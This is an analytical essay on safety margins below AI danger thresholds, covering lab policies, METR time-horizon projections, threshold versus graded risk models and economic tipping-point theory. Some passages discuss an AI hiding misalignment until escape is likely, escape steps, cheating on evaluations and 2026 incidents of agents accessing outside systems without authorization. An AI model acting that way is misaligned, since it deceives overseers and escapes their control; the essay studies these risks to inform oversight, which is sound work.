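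Readers soon disagreed about whether the tests triggered below the red line at all. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and replicating on its own. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it called a 50% success rate on five such tasks a "yellow line", beyond which it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the red line. A critic accused the company of turning its red line into a yellow one. He withdrew the charge after another reader pointed out that the policy had described the five tasks as placeholders. On that reading, the red line was a 50% success rate across the whole range of similar tasks, of which the five were only examples.

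This meant that Anthropic had not changed its policy, but it left the yellow line with little buffer. If the five tasks are typical of the range, a model exactly at the red line has an even chance of passing fewer than three of them and so not triggering the test. Anthropic did make the test more sensitive by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. It is hard to say how much that helped, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

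By May 2025, Anthropic's policy no longer specified the size of the buffer. It required models to be "sufficiently" far below a threshold, and if the company could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed it. For AI research, it would be enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. This checkpoint was a wide buffer, since these lengths are 6 and 4 doublings below the danger threshold in the worked example. However, a model with a measured time horizon of 12 or 16 hours has probably passed the checkpoint, and the company then has to argue that the model is still far enough below the threshold itself.

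### Margins in regulation and outside advice

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to sort risks into measurable tiers based on capabilities and to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability gains after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as under-elicitation, and safeguards that fail or are circumvented.

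These match several terms in the formulas above. Gains after the assessment are the growth between tests, under-elicitation shifts the measured capability, and failing safeguards raise p. The Code has no example about misjudging where danger begins, though one item, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, could cover it. It leaves each company to choose the size of a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". Signatories must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office and list the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. With this information, a regulator could check whether a company's margin is consistent with its own forecasts.

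In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describe two ways to compare a test result with a threshold. A company can check whether the average result is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they advise more testing with a larger sample.

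The two comparisons often disagree. Suppose the red line is a time horizon of 32 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passes on its estimate of about 12 hours but fails on its upper end of 66 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passes on both, at 2.7 and 5.8 hours. The trial of novices in biology was similarly ambiguous. It found no improvement but could not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

More testing helps if the uncertainty comes from a small sample. Halving the width of an interval typically takes four times as much data, which is feasible for short tasks but expensive for long ones. More testing will not show whether 32 hours was the right place for the line.

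Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, such as setting a threshold at halfway to the level of human experts. They recommend this especially for models whose developers intend to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a company cannot withdraw those models later. On the virology test mentioned earlier, halfway would be about 11%, and the best models score about 52%. A company using this margin on this test would have had to act long ago, even though the laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025.

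### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Companies have often strengthened their safeguards once they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a red line, rather than setting a numerical buffer below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls ASL-3, designed to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic explained in its report that Opus 4 did clearly better in key tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, for which it had ruled out the need. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the fear that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

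A trigger of this kind usefully widens the buffer as uncertainty grows, because a company that knows less has to act earlier. The formula does the same. But the size of the buffer also depends on what "rule out" means. For the company in the worked example, reducing the chance of being past the threshold to 5% requires a buffer of 3.3 doublings, which means stopping at 13 hours. Reducing it to 1% requires 4.7 doublings. Neither company has published such a percentage, so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt would trigger the safeguards.

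The trigger also worked in May 2025 because the required response was manageable. Anthropic had begun preparing the protections when it released Sonnet 3.7, and it could remove them later if it found that Opus 4 did not need them. A company can more easily admit that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability when the consequence is a set of filters and security controls than when it is a halt.

OpenAI had less time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the preceding few days. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had rated its earlier flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path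 to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, with stronger protections.

A buffer in capability is meant to keep a company from building a model beyond the red line. The 25 days between the doubt and the confirmation did not do that, because the additional tests measured what Astra could already do. If the results were right, the model had probably been past the line when OpenAI first raised the possibility. The early announcement did give the company time to strengthen its controls before release.

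### METR's projection for April 2026

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains one of the few published safety arguments that state a margin in hours. METR assessed whether models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months could be dangerous. It started from the model's measured horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and the past growth in the horizons of OpenAI's models. It re-estimated both many times from random samples of its data and projected each estimate forward. It also started the projections about two months earlier, in case OpenAI had equally capable models internally before the release.

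METR took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. This was below the 20 hours that METR still considered too short for a catastrophe.

In doublings, the argument looks like this:

```
measured horizon to projection:   2 h 42 min → 13 h 25 min   2.3 doublings
projection to the judged-safe level:   13 h 25 min → 20 h    0.6 doublings
20 hours to the danger threshold:                            unknown
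```

The first line allows generously for growth. The second is narrow, but it matters less than the third. METR did not estimate how far above 20 hours the danger begins. It relied partly on the observation that AI agents do worse in real life than in its tests. Agents solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine or organize a simple party. METR also expected the projected models to fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take a day.

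If the conditional risk is 10%, a 20-hour model meets the 0.1% limit only if METR's best guess for the danger threshold is high enough. With an uncertainty of 2 doublings, the best guess would have to be at least 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. With 3 doublings, it would have to be about 2,500 hours, or 15 months. Neither guess is unreasonable, and both fall within the range of the forecasts for automated coding. But in the worked example, where the best guess is 128 hours, a 20-hour model has a 9% chance of being past the threshold and an expected risk of 0.9%.

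Later measurements came close to METR's bound or exceeded it. By early March 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and it later gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These results do not refute the projection, because both models are Anthropic's and the bound applied only to OpenAI's models, not to the most capable model in the world. METR had also enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, though its re-estimates of older models suggest that this does not explain all of the difference.

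GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison because OpenAI developed it, although METR published its results in June, two months after the projection ended. Its horizon is 11.3 hours, well within the bound, if cheating attempts count as failures, but more than four doublings above the bound if they count as successes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice moved the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR's allowance for growth covered uncertainty about the trend, but no one extrapolating from the earlier model could have foreseen how much the scoring rule would matter.

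METR acknowledged that it had been making such projections for only about eight months, and it warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It also disclosed that it had relied on confidential information from OpenAI about whether its assumptions were reasonable, and that it had not independently verified this information.

### Whether honest buffers forbid too much

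One objection is that these buffers are far too large. With an uncertainty of 3 doublings, the company in the worked example would have to stop at a horizon of one hour. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed that level in 2025, and people use far more capable models every day. One could conclude that a rule that would have forbidden these models is too strict to take seriously.

This result depends partly on the invented best guess. If we guess that danger begins at 2,000 hours instead of 128, the same rule allows a 16-hour model. But the conclusion still holds with real forecasts. Suppose danger begins with a superhuman coder. A model with an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which roughly corresponds to a 50% horizon of 16 hours, then has a 2.7% chance of being past the threshold on Jurkovic's distribution and a 1.1% chance on Lifland's. With a conditional risk of 10%, the expected risk is 0.27% or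 0.11%, so the model exceeds the 0.1% limit on both, though only slightly on Lifland's. If safeguards or good evidence of a low propensity reduced the conditional risk to 3%, the model would pass on both.

The calculation shows that a company can't consistently release a model like today's if it accepts wide uncertainty about the threshold, a nearby best guess, a conditional risk of 10% and a limit of 0.1%. It has to hold back the model or change at least one of the four. This doesn't prove that today's models are too dangerous to use, because the company may have good reasons to think that the threshold is further away or that its safeguards work. It may also decide that the benefits justify a higher limit. With a limit of 1%, the company in the original example could go on to 22 hours. But a company can't justify keeping the strict limit and choosing a narrow distribution just because the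 wide one is inconvenient.

Companies can also object that stopping achieves little if their competitors continue. This objection matters under the second rule, because a company that stops gives up its own benefit and may barely reduce the risk to the world. Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds to the models already available. If every company did so, each release would raise the baseline for the next, and total risk could grow quickly in small steps. Anthropic likewise wrote in its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

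## Where threshold and graded models recommend different decisions

If a company is very unsure where danger begins, the expected risk of a single release is nearly the same whether danger starts at a threshold or grows by degrees. But companies release AI models in series and observe what happens after each release. Over a series, the threshold and graded models imply different total risks, different conclusions from a year without incidents, and different advice about when to stop releasing models.

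### Repeated releases at one level

Suppose the company in the worked example makes ten releases at a time horizon of 32 hours. It thinks there is a 15.9% chance that this level is past the danger threshold, and the conditional risk is 10%, so each release on its own has an expected risk of 1.59%.

On the threshold model, all ten releases are on the same side of the threshold. If danger begins above 32 hours, even a thousand such releases would be harmless. If it begins lower, each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, assuming for now that these chances are independent. On the simplest graded model, every release at 32 hours has an actual risk of 1.59%, independent of the others.

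```
one shared threshold:      0.159 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)   = 10.3%
independent graded risk:   1 − (1 − 0.0159)¹⁰    = 14.8%
```

| Releases at 32 hours | Total risk, one shared threshold | Total risk, independent graded risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 80% |
| Without end | 15.9% | approaches 100% |

With a shared threshold, the total risk can never exceed 15.9%, the chance that 32 hours is dangerous at all. Independent risks have no such limit, and Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Someone who never stops taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in ten thousand each time, the total chance of ruin passes one half after about 6,900 repetitions. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must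 treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

Under the threshold model, this conclusion doesn't hold for a company that stays at 32 hours, because there is an 84% chance that no number of repetitions would do any harm. It is more relevant to a company that keeps making its models more capable, since that company will eventually pass any threshold that exists. Taleb and colleagues themselves make an exception for the earth's natural variations, which they treat as practically free of risk because the planet has survived trillions of them.

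The two columns differ more because of what the releases have in common than because of how sharp the threshold is. Suppose danger rises over half a doubling, as in the earlier slope example, and the company is still unsure of the centre by 2 doublings. Ten releases then carry a total risk of about 12%, and a thousand about 36%. Although this model is graded, its totals are much closer to those of a shared threshold because all the releases depend on the same unknown centre.

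Releases can also share the conditional risk. If the 10% is the chance that the company's training method produces models that will try to escape, then for ten models trained in the same way, either all of them will try or none will. In the extreme case, ten releases together carry no more risk than one release, or 1.59%. A company has to decide which of its uncertainties apply to every release at once before it adds up its risks over a year.

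### What a safe release proves

A release that causes no catastrophe is some evidence that the model was not past the danger threshold. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Before the release, the chance that the model is past the threshold is F. The chance that it is past the threshold and nothing happens is F × (1 − p), and the chance that nothing happens at all is 1 − p × F. Dividing one by the other gives

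```
P(past the threshold, given no catastrophe) = F × (1 − p) / (1 − p × F)
```

If crossing the threshold always caused catastrophe (p = 1), one safe release would prove that the level is below the threshold. If p is 10%, one safe release lowers the chance that the level is above the threshold only from 15.9% to 14.5%. Each further safe release multiplies the odds by 0.9, so the chance is 6.2% after ten safe releases in total and drops below 1% after 28.

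On the threshold model, ten safe releases give the company reason to worry a little less about 32-hour models. The eleventh release has an expected risk of 0.62% instead of 1.59%. On the simplest graded model, in which the company knows the curve, the eleventh release is exactly as risky as the first, because the earlier ten were safe by chance, though each was quite likely to be.

Safeguards make this kind of evidence weaker. If they reduce p to 1%, a safe release lowers the estimated chance that the model is past the threshold from 15.9% to 15.7%. The risk is ten times lower, but the company learns almost nothing about whether it needed the safeguards.

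Safe releases are even less informative about the next level up. Before any release, the chance that a 64-hour model is past the threshold is 30.9%. One safe release at 32 hours lowers this chance to 29.7%. If crossing the threshold always brought immediate catastrophe, the same release would lower it to 17.8%, since the company could then rule out every threshold up to 32 hours.

Even with such perfect feedback, the company would have no reason to speed up. Its chance of crossing the threshold in the next doubling, given that it has not crossed already, is 9.8% from 16 to 32 hours, 17.8% from 32 to 64, 27.7% from 64 to 128 and 38.3% from 128 to 256. This hazard rate rises because each safe step rules out some of the places where the threshold could have been, and the remaining probability is concentrated further up. Under the cost-benefit rule for stopping, steps far above the best guess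 wrongly seemed to add little risk again. That defect disappears here only because the company can be certain that it has not yet crossed, which it can't be when p is 10%.

### Harm that comes late

In the models so far, a catastrophe either follows a release promptly or doesn't happen. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study what changes when the harm comes some time after a threshold is crossed. They compare this to skating on thin ice towards the middle of a lake. The ice may crack some time before it breaks, and a skater who turned back in between would be closer to the shore when it broke. In their model, however, no one can hear the crack, which means that no one can observe the threshold being crossed.

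They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the delay between trigger and catastrophe is exponentially distributed, a pending catastrophe has the same chance of arriving each month, and the legacy of a single past step shrinks steadily.

Suppose that crossing the danger threshold always leads to catastrophe, but after a delay that averages two years. The company releases a 32-hour model and then waits. The legacy is 15.9% at first, 12.8% after six months, 6.5% after two years and 1.5% after five. If the company had not waited, and time horizons had doubled every four months, its models would have reached about 2,000 hours after two years. The evidence about the 32-hour model would have arrived after six doublings, too late to affect the decisions that depended on it.

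The legacy also depends on how fast the company reached its present level. If its models' time horizons doubled every four months on the way to 32 hours, and it deployed models at every level, the legacy on arrival is 13.8%. If the time horizons doubled once a year, it is 10.8%, because more of any pending catastrophes would have happened by then. Two companies with the same models and the same beliefs about the threshold can therefore face different risks if they progressed at different speeds. This is a reason to go slowly even if the company doesn't use the extra time for research.

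A misaligned AI could weaken the evidence further by waiting to act. A failed escape attempt would probably lead people to shut the AI down, so a model that understood this would have a reason to behave well until it was confident of success. The p in the update formula is the chance of catastrophe during the period the company observes, which may be much lower than the chance of catastrophe eventually. If half of the 10% conditional risk comes from models that would wait, a safe release lowers the chance of being past the threshold to 15.2% rather than 14.5%. If all of the risk comes from such models, the chance stays at 15.9% however many releases go well.

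Waiting of this kind doesn't fit an exponential delay, because the AI would act when it had enough access or when its overseers had relaxed. An ice sheet past its tipping point melts whether or not anyone is watching, so time without melting is reassuring. Years of good behaviour from an AI under tight restrictions would be poor evidence about what it would do once the company loosened them, even though those years would be the company's main temptation to loosen them.

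### What economists advise near an unknown tipping point

Economists have studied similar decisions for decades, mostly about natural resources and the climate. Their advice depends on whether they assume a fixed threshold at an unknown level or a recurring hazard.

In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, Tsur and Zemel consider a resource, such as the water in a lake, that people profit from using but wildlife also depends on. If the water falls too low, the ecosystem may suddenly collapse. In one version of their model, the collapse happens as soon as the water reaches a critical level that nobody knows in advance. In the other, chance events such as disease or bad weather cause the collapse, and they are more likely to do so when the water is low.

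When the critical level is unknown, the best policy has a range of stopping points. Suppose, for illustration, that the range runs from 40 to 60 metres. A manager who starts at 80 metres should draw the lake down to 60, and one who starts at 30 should let it refill to 40. A manager who starts between 40 and 60 should keep the level where it is. Drawing more water would risk a collapse, while letting the lake refill would give up useful water without making anything safer, since the present level has already proved safe.

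When chance events recur, no level can be proved safe, because a lake that survived at 50 metres this year may collapse at the same level next year. There is then a single best level, and the manager should move towards it from either side, even if that means giving up water after many years without trouble.

Under the threshold model, an AI company should hold at the highest capability level that has proved safe, while under the graded model it should go back if that level is above the best one. A company that had overshot its own target would therefore keep its latest AI model in use under the threshold model and withdraw it under the graded model. But the advice to hold assumes that reaching the threshold causes an immediate and certain collapse. If the chance of collapse at the threshold is only 10%, or the collapse comes after a long delay, the company does not know that its present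 level is safe, and the case for holding there is much weaker.

Tsur and Zemel also found that if the hazard is the same at every water level, the size of the loss has no effect on the best policy, because restraint doesn't change the probability of disaster. The same logic underlies the objection that an AI company achieves little by stopping while its competitors continue.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assume that warming past an unknown temperature irreversibly changes the climate system. Their policymaker learns that the temperatures the world has already reached did not trigger this change. In their model, an extra ton of carbon dioxide raises the chance of crossing the threshold, and it may do more damage once the threshold has been crossed. These two effects raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% in their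 main simulations.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, found that the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, increasingly so over time, and lowers peak warming by up to half a degree Celsius. They recommend slowing warming and stopping it sooner, but not immediately, because some further warming is still worth the risk in their model. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than they assume would stop warming earlier.

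Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, object that such models treat the full impact of tipping as immediate and known in advance. In their model, the current temperature affects how likely the climate is to tip, and the harm can unfold over time. Their benchmark estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon is $125, compared with $35 in an influential earlier model without these risks. Part of the difference comes from uncertainty about economic growth. They reach high estimates without assuming an extreme disaster, which suggests that the case for caution in climate policy does not depend only on unlikely, extreme outcomes.

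### Turning back and resuming

Liski and Salanié show how the advice changes when a planner doesn't know whether a catastrophe is already on its way. In their main formula, a planner who has been moving up should stop where

```
gain from going slightly further = k × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]
```

Here π is the legacy, h is the hazard rate, D is the damage from a catastrophe, D′ is how much D grows if the planner is slightly further along when the catastrophe strikes, and k allows for the delay. If π is 0, the planner only has to worry about triggering a catastrophe, as in the work on unknown thresholds. If π is 1, a catastrophe is certain, so the planner only has to worry about making it worse.

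A higher legacy, meaning a higher chance that the catastrophe is already coming, can make the planner either bolder or more careful. If the damage would be about the same at any level, D′ is small, and a higher legacy should lead the planner to go further and collect the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one simulation of an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system, the planner stops at an infection level of 50 if there is no legacy and at 110 if the collapse is certain.

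If the damage depends strongly on the level, the planner should retreat first. In another simulation, where infections have already reached 230, the planner imposes a complete lockdown, waits while the legacy shrinks, and then lets infections return to 230 but no higher. The lockdown lasts longer the more likely it was at the start that the collapse was already on its way.

An AI company that suspects it has already crossed the danger threshold can still switch off a model that has not yet acted. In Liski and Salanié's model, by contrast, a catastrophe that has been triggered will arrive whatever the planner does. The fatalistic argument is therefore reasonable only once an AI has escaped for good, even if the company believes that a takeover would be equally bad however capable its models were. For most companies, the policy of retreating and then returning is the better guide. They could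 restrict a model's access and the number of copies for a time, then relax the restrictions if nothing happens. This works only if a period without incidents is evidence of safety, which it would not be if the AI were waiting to act.

In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) assume that passing an unknown tipping point raises the probability of a catastrophe without making it immediate, which is closer to the AI case. Their decision-makers need a record of past actions to work out what they should now believe. An AI company would likewise need to record when it deployed each model, how widely and with what access. A later decision-maker who knew only the latest model's capability could not calculate how much risk remained from earlier deployments.

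### Whether small steps help

On the threshold model, going in small steps can be more dangerous than going in large ones. If the company in the worked example goes straight from a harmless model to one release at 128 hours, the total risk is 5%. If it also releases models at 32 and 64 hours on the way, the total is 9.1%, because each model past the threshold has its own 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The intermediate releases are useful, and people may learn to defend against such models. But the company gets little evidence in return for the extra risk, since each safe release barely changes its estimate.

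Small steps help more if a company can tell immediately that it has crossed the threshold and if overshooting makes things worse. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a case. Someone draws on a reserve, such as a fish stock, that also fluctuates randomly. The reserve tips when it falls to an unknown level, and the outcome is better if more of it is left at that moment.

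There are three cases, depending on the details. In the first, the best policy is to let the reserve grow to a certain level, which depends on the lowest point it has reached so far, and take only the excess. In the second, the best policy is to take a large amount at once and then follow this cautious rule. In the third, no best policy exists. The owner would like to take a large amount at once but stop exactly at the tipping point if it lies on the way, which is impossible without knowing where it is. The closest alternative is to draw the reserve down very fast but continuously, to notice when it tips.

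Companies can't raise capability continuously in this way, because a model keeps improving between tests. Frequent testing during training comes closer to the continuous policy, if the tests would detect that the model had crossed the threshold.

Décamps and colleagues also show that the owner learns something new about the tipping point from random fluctuations only when the reserve reaches a new low. Similarly, a company that releases several models below its previous best learns nothing about higher levels. In the threshold model with a low conditional risk, however, the company keeps learning slowly about the levels it has already reached.

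### Accidents before a catastrophe

On the graded model, a catastrophe is usually the worst of many possible accidents, and smaller ones are more common, so a company should expect to see some of those first. Suppose there are on average 20 serious but containable accidents for every catastrophe. If each release at 32 hours carries a 1.59% risk of catastrophe, it also causes about 0.32 containable accidents on average, and the chance of seeing none in ten releases is only 4%. Ten releases without one would therefore be good evidence that the company had overestimated its risk.

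Under the threshold model, harm need not appear before an AI model crosses the threshold. If an escape requires five steps and AI models reliably fail at the last one, there may be no harm at all until one succeeds at that step. The absence of harm is therefore compatible with being just below the threshold. Observers may still notice AI models completing the first four steps, but the company has to look for these warnings because they need not cause any damage.

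In 2026, AI developers reported several incidents in which their own agents accessed outside systems without authorization. None led to a catastrophe. Under the graded model, these are the smaller accidents we would expect first, and they are a reason to raise the estimate of risk at current capability levels. If such incidents become more frequent or serious as models improve, a developer can use the trend to estimate how fast the risk is growing.

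On the threshold model, the incidents show that AI models can already do part of what an escape requires, so a developer can no longer argue that its models are safe because they could not reach outside systems. How much this changes the estimated threshold depends on what the developer believed before. If it had considered reaching outside systems the hardest step, it might lower its best guess from 128 hours to 64, which would double the expected risk of a 32-hour model to 3.1%. If it had thought the hardest step was for a model to keep running while people tried to shut it down, its best guess might hardly change.

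The incidents are also evidence about propensity, which matters in both the threshold and graded models. Suppose a developer thought the conditional risk was equally likely to be 2% or 18%, an average of 10%, and that incidents like these were three times as likely if the risk is 18%. It should raise its average to 14%. With the same threshold estimate, the expected risk at 32 hours would rise from 1.6% to 2.2%. However, the factor of three could be too high, because an agent that breaks rules to complete a task people gave it may have no tendency to seek control for itself.

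The incidents are fairly weak evidence for the graded model over the threshold model. If someone considered the two equally plausible beforehand, and thought such incidents had an 80% chance of occurring under the graded model and a 40% chance under the threshold model, they would now give the graded model a probability of two thirds. That is too low to count on a further, larger warning before a catastrophe. We also know only of incidents that someone detected, and the most dangerous AI would be the least likely to leave an early trace.

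### What it is worth to find the threshold

Research that locates the danger threshold is valuable if it can change a decision. Suppose that releasing a 32-hour model would bring a benefit worth 1% of the harm of a catastrophe. The expected harm is 1.59% on the same scale, so the company should hold the model back. If research could reveal the exact threshold before the company decided, there is an 84% chance that it would be above 32 hours, and the company could then release the model safely and get the whole benefit. On average, the research is worth 84% of that benefit.

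If danger rises gradually around an unknown centre, finding the centre is less useful, because some risk remains even when the result is favourable. The company should release the model only if the remaining risk is below 1%. The table gives the average value of finding the centre, after subtracting that remaining risk.

| How danger rises | Value of finding the centre, as a share of the release's benefit |
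|---|---|
| At a sharp threshold | 84% |
| Over a slope of half a doubling | 71% |
| Over a slope of 2 doublings | 24% |
| Along a curve that the company already knows | 0% |

In the last row, the company knows that the risk is 1.59%, so it could learn nothing new from research on where danger lies. It would do better to spend the money on safeguards, or on finding out whether the harm or the benefit is as large as it thinks.

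The best kind of research also differs. For a sharp threshold, the company would want to know which step of an escape is hardest and whether its models can do it. Testing that step could be more useful than running many general capability tests. For a gradual slope, it would want to measure how often things go wrong at several levels of capability and fit a curve to the results. Cai and colleagues suggest that their climate model could help decide which scientific studies would reduce policymakers' uncertainty most cheaply. An AI company could do something similar with its own estimates, but it does not know which shape is right, so it would have to choose at least some studies that would be useful either way.

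### Sudden and gradual onset in biology

For some decisions, whether danger rises suddenly or gradually hardly matters, even over decades. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether society should speed up science if this would also bring forward the date when people can engineer deadly viruses. The main scenario is a "discrete jump" in the annual risk of a biological catastrophe and excludes dangers from misaligned AI.

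Clancy calculates that, excluding catastrophes that would end civilization, faster science is worthwhile if the new dangers add less than about 0.15% to annual mortality. This holds under various assumptions about when those dangers begin.

Spreading the onset over time would change such a calculation very little. Suppose the danger brings a constant annual harm, discounted at 2% a year. If the danger arrives gradually over 20 years instead of all at once in the middle of that period, the present value of the harm rises by only 0.7%, because the harm avoided in the later years nearly cancels the extra harm in the early ones.

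Forecasts would not settle whether the threshold or the graded model is right. Clancy draws on a tournament in which experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That is about 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05% a year afterwards. Either a sudden jump followed by better defences or a slow rise and fall would fit these figures. The forecasters disagreed far more about the size of the danger. By Clancy's estimate, the annual risk of extinction implied by the experts' figures is 140 times that implied by the figures from generalists with good forecasting records.

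The onset's shape has little effect in the calculation above, but that result doesn't carry over to a company deciding on AI releases. Clancy considers a single choice, whether to speed up science as a whole, and the answer depends on the total harm over many years. An AI company makes a new choice with every release and can take into account what happened after the last one. Another difference is that the danger in the calculation arrives as time passes, whereas an AI company's own decisions determine how quickly it approaches the danger threshold and whether it stops before reaching it.

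## Fixed limits or safeguards that rise with capability

If expected risk rises smoothly with capability, a regulator could require slightly stronger safeguards for each slightly more capable model, instead of allowing every model below 32 hours and forbidding every model above. Most safety frameworks use fixed limits, which match a gradual rise in risk poorly but have practical advantages over a smooth rule.

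### Matching safeguards to expected risk

Suppose a regulator caps expected risk at 0.5% for the company in the worked example, whose best guess for the danger threshold is 128 hours, with a standard deviation of 2 doublings. Expected risk is p × F(c), so the safeguards have to push p down as F(c) grows:

```
highest allowed conditional risk = 0.5% / F(c)
```

| Time horizon | Chance of being past the threshold | Highest allowed conditional risk | Reduction needed from 10% |
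|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.3% | 22% | none |
| 16 hours | 6.7% | 7.5% | 1.3 times |
| 32 hours | 15.9% | 3.2% | 3.2 times |
| 64 hours | 30.9% | 1.6% | 6.2 times |
| 128 hours | 50% | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 256 hours | 69.1% | 0.7% | 14 times |

With a single red line at 32 hours, by contrast, the company must add safeguards that halve the conditional risk once its model crosses the line. The expected risk is almost 1.6% just below the line, drops to 0.8% just above it, and doesn't return to 1.6% until the model reaches 66 hours. A company that stops just short of the line to avoid adding the safeguards therefore ends up with a riskier model than one that crosses it and complies.

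A defender of fixed limits can reply that a limit is meant to make developers stop short of it, and that the problem here is the lack of any safeguards below 32 hours. Adding more thresholds would fix much of that problem. If there is a threshold at every doubling, and the safeguards at each step are strong enough for the top of that step, the rule is never too lax and is at most a little more than twice as strict as it needs to be.

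The objection about measurement error is harder to answer. If a test has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, a model whose true capability is half a doubling below the line will test above it about 20% of the time. The company may then have to halt because of a result that another laboratory would not reproduce. Under the graded rule, overestimating a 32-hour model by half a doubling only lowers its allowed conditional risk from 3.2% to 2.2%.

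### What fixed limits are good for

The graded rule depends on the conditional risk, which nobody can measure well. To enforce the table at 64 hours, an auditor would have to distinguish a conditional risk of 1.6% from one of 3.2%. Even if a simulated escape were a perfect stand-in for a real one, making that distinction would take about 600 independent trials. The trials would also have to use a model that was past the danger threshold and did not detect that it was in a simulation. Checking whether a model's score exceeds a fixed number is much easier, even with a noisy test.

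A fixed limit also commits a company before it knows how much it will want to continue. A company that has just trained a valuable model has a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards are good enough, and a graded rule lets it continue whenever it reaches that conclusion. A company could in principle write a graded schedule in advance too, but it would still have to judge for itself whether it had met the schedule.

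Fixed limits have constrained companies only loosely so far, because the companies wrote them and could rewrite them. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized the third version for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. A limit that a company can move as its models approach it offers little more protection than deciding at the time, though moving it publicly exposes the company to some criticism.

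Rivals can also use a limit to coordinate. Suppose several companies would each be willing to stop somewhere between 16 and 64 hours if the others did. Agreeing on the same level, and being able to see whether anyone has passed it, matters more than which level they choose. *Diario TI's OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about its own pause in September. Without shared standards, a company that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same, even if they have promised to take more care as models improve.

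### Prices and quantities

Economists have a standard way to compare fixed limits with rules that make each further step more expensive. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman considered a regulator who does not know exactly what it would cost firms to cut pollution. The regulator can limit emissions, which fixes the quantity but may be very expensive, or charge a fee, which caps what a firm will spend on cutting another ton but leaves the quantity uncertain. In AI, the fee could be a charge on capability, compulsory insurance, or a requirement for safeguards that cost more as models improve.

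Weitzman found that the better choice depends on two slopes. Translated to AI, with straight lines for both curves, the result is

```
advantage of a fee over a limit = v × (b − d) / (2 × b²)
```

Here b is how fast the benefit of one more doubling falls as capability rises, d is how fast the expected harm of one more doubling grows, and v is the variance of the regulator's error about the benefit. If d is larger than b, the limit is better, because a fee that is slightly too low then leads to a large overshoot, which is very harmful.

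For a known danger threshold, the case for a limit would be overwhelming, because the harm of one more step is zero until the threshold and enormous at it. Location uncertainty spreads this harm out. The expected harm of a small step is p × f(c) × H, where H is the harm of the catastrophe. On a normal curve, this grows fastest one standard deviation below the best guess, at a rate of

```
d = p × H × 0.242 / σ²
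```

The maximum value of the slope, d, is inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty. If we count a catastrophe as 1,000 units of harm, d is at most 97 units for the better-informed company, whose standard deviation is half a doubling, and at most 6 for the uncertain company, whose standard deviation is 2 doublings. Suppose the benefit of a further doubling falls by 10 units with each doubling. A limit is then better for the first company and a fee is better for the second, even though a catastrophe would do the same harm in both cases. If the benefit falls by only 2 units with each doubling, a limit can be better for both.

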